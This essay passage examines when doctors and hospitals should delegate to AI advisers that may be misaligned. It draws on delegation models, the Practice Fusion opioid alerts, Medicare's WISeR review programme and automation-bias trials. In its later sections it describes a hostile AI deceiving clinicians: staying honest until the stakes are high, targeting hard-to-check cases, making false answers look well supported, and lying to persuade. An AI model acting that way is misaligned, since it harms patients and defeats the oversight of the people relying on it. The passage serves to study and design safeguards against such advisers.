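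The doctor can delegate one kind of problem if they expect the AI to do better on average across the problems likely to arise. In one of the paper's examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it shut. Before deciding, Bob can rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the box. But he values money by its square root, so a $400 loss seems to him only four times as bad as a $25 loss.

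If Bob shared Alice's values, delegating to him would be worth about $29 on average. Given his actual values, it is worth about $23, so his extra knowledge easily outweighs his misalignment.

The paper also has Alice pay Bob $50, and its scoring method still favours delegation. In plain dollars, though, the fee is too high. Bob opens the box half the time, so even if Alice pays him only when he opens it, the fee costs her $25 on average and leaves her about $2 worse off than if she kept the box shut. A $40 fee would leave her about $3 better off. The published scores favour Bob because they credit avoided losses, and they count the fee as part of those losses for Bob but not for Alice.

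Bob's extra knowledge doesn't always make up for his bias. In another example, the box contains −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice earns $2 on average by always opening it. Bob can again rule out one wrong amount, but he either overvalues opening the box by $4 or undervalues it by $3, and Alice doesn't know which. An aligned Bob would earn her $2.33 on average, but the biased Bob earns her $1.92, so she should decide for herself.

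Delegating to an AI that knows no more than the person delegating can still be worthwhile if the AI can do things the person can't. For example, Alice has access to three boxes, which are worth $0.67 each on average if she opens the right ones. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises his average to $1.90. Alice would gain from delegating to Bob even if he charged her a dollar.

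In the extreme case, delegating to a hostile agent can be the better choice if its worst option is better than one's own best option. An AI that can interpret heart recordings in a clinic with no cardiologist has this kind of advantage, but its worst advice would not necessarily be better than having no specialist. Greater capability can also make things worse. According to the paper, a capable AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may create situations they would never have faced.

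### The Practice Fusion alerts

Two health-care systems are real examples of biased advisers. The older one, Practice Fusion's electronic health records software, was rule-based rather than modern AI. Doctors' offices used it, and it displayed alerts about patients' care during appointments. In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

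Practice Fusion admitted asking an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. According to the Justice Department, drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes drafted the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

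The alert promoted the manufacturer's sales, and the payment could bias the advice only towards more prescriptions. This matches the biased AI in the example, with a positive f. In the example, though, the doctor roughly knows the adviser's goal, while these doctors had no reason to think that a drug company had paid for the advice. The default for most patients in pain is not to prescribe an extended-release opioid, and in such a group, following an adviser with a large enough bias is worse than ignoring it.

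Doctors could dismiss the alert, but that offers little protection to someone who believes the advice is neutral. Stronger safeguards came only with the settlement, which required the company to publish documents about its conduct and to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alerts in advance.

### Medicare's WISeR model

The second system is still running in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) assigns each company to one state and sets the end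 of the programme for December 2031.

Medicare is the decision-maker here and the companies are its advisers, though in practice they do more than advise. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

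Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a company refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules, it can receive a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on that procedure in that region. It receives no such payment for an approval, so any bias from the payments would be towards refusal.

Refusing a request can benefit the patient as well as save money. CMS (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit, and an agency official said that such services can cause physical harm and psychological stress. A company with these incentives is also far from hostile as the models define it. It gains nothing by approving a harmful procedure, and it has a reason to refuse the weakest requests first, because those refusals are the most likely to be upheld on appeal.

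Doctors may have the opposite bias. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (Yaver, 2026) criticises WISeR but acknowledges that traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, also creates an incentive problem. If a treatment needs the support of both a doctor who overvalues it and a reviewer who undervalues it, the reviewer, as the stricter of the two, decides.

In the evenly spread group, patients gain 0.19 on average from a doctor who overvalues treatment by 0.5. Adding a reviewer who undervalues treatment by 0.2 raises the average gain to 0.24, but one who undervalues treatment by 0.8 lowers it to 0.09. So the review helps patients only if the reviewer is less biased than the doctor.

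CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals:

- A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal.
- CMS audits decisions and can cut a company's pay if they are inaccurate or late.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense.
- The company earns nothing from a refusal that it reverses on a resubmission within 120 days, or that a successful appeal overturns.
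- Doctors who submit at least 10 requests and have at least 90% of them approved can become exempt from review.

The payment rules protect patients only when somebody contests a refusal. If doctors successfully contested 40% of wrongful refusals, a company would still be paid for the other 60% unless an audit caught them. The company also earns more by refusing expensive procedures, because its rate of pay depends on the procedure's price. A single limit on refusals would therefore have the same weakness as the single quota for patients with different insurance, and CMS would need a separate limit for each procedure. None of the safeguards above sets such a limit.

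*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm, in the programme's first year. It draws on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

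CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. It told the Ohio company that it had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. It complained to the Washington company about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

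Only the complaint about denial patterns suggests a bias. Backlogs and broken portals are failures of competence. A company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, although it saves money by employing fewer reviewers. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. To tell bias from disorganisation, CMS would need to know how many refused patients met the coverage rules and how many approved patients did not. An honest but careless reviewer would make both kinds of mistake, whereas a reviewer biased towards refusal would mostly refuse patients who met the rules.

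*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on the government's use of automated decisions. Congress has not ended the programme, called WISeR. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The stopgap law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

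## What clinicians do with advice that may be wrong

Trust, distrust and hedging work as policies only if doctors can carry them out. A doctor who has decided to ignore an AI's recommendation may still give in to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A doctor who has decided to follow the AI may still overrule it and reject advice that would have helped, an error called under-use. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments and finds many examples of both errors.

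### Errors planted by experimenters

In the most direct tests, experimenters deliberately put errors in the advice they give doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

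Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the first group at 84.9% and the second at 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on each of them.

The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI at all. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an older pilot study, compared 50 general practitioners' answers about skin lesions before and after they saw made-up AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by about 6 points.

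Explaining an AI's output doesn't reliably stop wrong advice from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence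 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light helps only if those three models are honest.

Experience also protects clinicians from wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

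With real systems, the harm can be much smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists erred by adopting its output in only 12 of those. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, found no detectable difference between notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it could also mean that they made little use of it.

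### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who at first wrongly trusts an AI could correct the mistake by watching what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors do this.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were false, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whichever label they had.

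The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. On average, about 19 of 27 treated patients recovered in the first group and 12 of 17 in the second, which is the same rate. Yet the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

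Neither experiment had a group that saw no AI labels, so some of the mistaken belief that the useless drug worked may have had nothing to do with the AI. People easily credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The gap between the two groups of patients is harder to explain without the AI, because only the labels differed.

In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels detectably more than the others did. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system might be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and doctors have no other information. That could justify the early treatment decisions, but not the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

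The results are discouraging for a doctor who has two AIs and doesn't know which one is aligned. Treating one patient on whom the AIs disagree identifies the aligned AI only if the doctor acts on the outcome. It would be safer for the hospital to record which AI was right and switch the doctor to that one.

### Good advice that doctors reject

Doctors also lose a lot by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with the AI still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

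In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time. Professors who rejected it were right in 42% of cases, and junior residents in one case out of six.

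Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI called CORA, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians who followed it on every question would have scored about five points higher than they did by using their judgement. They rejected 31 of its wrong answers, but also 61 of its right ones.

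### Is judging each case better than a fixed policy?

CORA's errors were ordinary mistakes, so that comparison favours trusting the AI. The physicians' ability to resist bad advice matters more if the AI might be hostile.

This ability depended heavily on the citations. When physicians thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one 77% of the time, but they also gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong 65% of the time. When no source seemed to support CORA, the figures were 34% and 8%. Apparent support made physicians far more willing to switch and much worse at telling good advice from bad. (The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and nobody randomised the citations.)

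The table is a rough illustration and does not come from Chanda and colleagues. It gives the share of questions the physician would get right, assuming the same rates applied to an AI that was always right if aligned and always wrong if hostile.

| Policy | Aligned AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 71% | 71% |
| Follow it every time | 100% | 0% |
| Judge each case | 90% | 46% |
| Judge each case, when every answer seems well sourced | 93% | 25% |

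Judging each case would beat both fixed policies if the alignment weight a, read as a probability, were between 0.57 and 0.81. If every answer seemed well sourced, that range would shrink to 0.67–0.79. Ordinary scepticism is therefore a usable hedge, but it would be much less useful against an AI that could make its false answers look well supported. Physicians might grow more suspicious of an AI that was always wrong, though the experiments with false patient labels suggest this could happen slowly.

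### How a recommendation changes a doctor's choice

A doctor can judge an AI's reliability correctly and still follow it too often. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for overruling it. A doctor who goes against the algorithm and is wrong may face an audit or a complaint, or feel worse than after making the same mistake while following the algorithm.

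Let Δ be this extra cost, and let the stakes be equal, so that either kind of mistake otherwise costs 1. After a recommendation to treat, withholding treatment from a patient who would have benefited costs 1 + Δ. The doctor therefore treats if

q × (1 + Δ) > 1 − q, which means q > 1/(2 + Δ),

where q is the patient's chance of benefit. After a recommendation not to treat, the extra cost falls on unneeded treatment, and the doctor treats only if q is above (1 + Δ)/(2 + Δ). With Δ = 1, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/2. For every patient with a chance between them, the recommendation settles the matter, even if the doctor has already taken account of the information in it.

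In the 30% group with a = 0.6, a patient the AI recommends treating has a 39% chance of benefit. The doctor shouldn't treat this patient, but will if Δ is above about 0.56. The doctor then follows the AI in every case and loses 0.10 per patient, despite having correctly worked out that its advice isn't good enough to act on.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm make a recommendation less often if it is especially hard to overrule, and that it return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. That answer withholds some information, but it lets doctors use their own in the borderline cases where they are most likely to have something to add.

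Their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), considers what a person would decide in each case after a recommendation for an action, a recommendation against it, or no recommendation. It assumes only that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action, and it leaves open why people comply. A recommendation then changes a decision only if the person would have decided differently alone and is willing to comply. The best use of advice is therefore to correct mistakes that people would make alone, in cases where they will listen.

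In an online experiment testing this, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with a randomly assigned algorithm. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people comply only when they are uncertain. They outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This is unusual, since people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16 of the 53 articles in a review the paper cites.

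In both papers, the algorithm's designer wants good decisions. But a hostile AI that could choose when to give advice would withhold it when it would have helped, so the hospital should decide which cases get advice.

### When people see conflicting opinions

In theory, a doctor with one aligned and one misaligned AI should rely on their advice when they agree and often take the default action when they disagree. Experiments suggest that people rely too readily on advice the AIs agree on, and hardly ever take the default action when the AIs disagree.

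In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 laypeople predicted things such as a stranger's income with advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. In the income task, participants were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three. Participants with five AIs did no better than those with three.

Participants who started with the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when the AIs were split. When five AIs were split three to two, the closest case to two opposed advisers, seeing the advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

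People may trust agreement even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Participants followed the AI more when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them disagree had no effect. A doctor might likewise be wrongly reassured when two copies of one model agree.

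Many people also don't bother to get a second opinion. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, participants blended recommendations from two AIs with their own guess. In some rounds, they had to type a code to see the second AI's advice. They did so in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. The tasks also changed between rounds, so the code's length may not explain the whole drop, but 20 of the 69 participants didn't get the advice in any of these rounds. A hospital that relies on two AIs should show both reports automatically.

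People sometimes choose an adviser for the reasons it gives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. The most popular adviser, chosen 40% of the time, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. These dilemmas have no correct answer, and there are good reasons to want a challenge from someone who shares your values. But a misaligned AI could use the same appeal to make bad advice attractive.

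### Planted errors are not a strategy

Experimenters choose the errors they plant in advance, and those errors serve no goal. An AI with an aim of its own could target patients for whom the doctor is least able to check its advice, stay honest until the stakes are high, and adapt its argument to the doctor's objections. The mammogram experiment imitated the early honesty by starting with ten correct suggestions, but it didn't test how much those suggestions added to the harm.

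Some experiments come closer to testing a misaligned AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) instructs an AI to persuade people of an assigned answer, build rapport, lie if that helps and never change its position. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives an AI adviser a hidden incentive and asks participants to guess its aim before revealing it. The doctors in the planted-error trials faced no such adviser, so a hostile AI could cause greater losses than those trials found.

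The trials could also overstate the danger to a doctor who has been warned that a particular AI may be working against the patient. The physicians in the trials knew that language models make mistakes, which is a weaker warning.

### Limits set before the advice arrives

None of these experiments tested whether doctors can ignore an AI when told to. But physicians in the 2025 trial did worse with flawed advice even though they could choose whether to consult it, and the model in which overruling the AI has a downside for the doctor explains how advice can sway a doctor who doubts it. A hospital that decides not to trust an AI should therefore hide its recommendations from doctors.

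The same precaution makes hedging easier. If a hospital follows the AI for only half its patients, its software can hide the advice about the other half. If the hospital caps extreme reports, the software can change a 95% to a 67% before the doctor reads it, so the doctor doesn't have to try to ignore the higher number.

Doctors who reject good advice lose some of the AI's benefit, so a hospital that trusts the AI could require a written reason for overruling it. This would also make it harder to overrule the AI when it is wrong, so the requirement makes sense only if the AI is very probably aligned.

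Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish between making a choice and choosing how to make it. People often settle on a rule or a delegate beforehand so that they have less to consider when the time comes. A treatment quota is one such rule. It limits the damage even if the doctor can't tell which recommendations are bad, whereas case-by-case judgement fails most often when bad advice looks well supported.

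The evidence for quotas is still indirect, because none of these experiments compared a quota with case-by-case judgement. The hiring experiment supports a rule about when to give advice, and the traffic-light trial shows that better cues can improve judgement without a fixed limit. To test quotas directly, researchers could give advice with the same planted errors to two groups of doctors, one with a quota and one without, and count the patients harmed and missed in each group.
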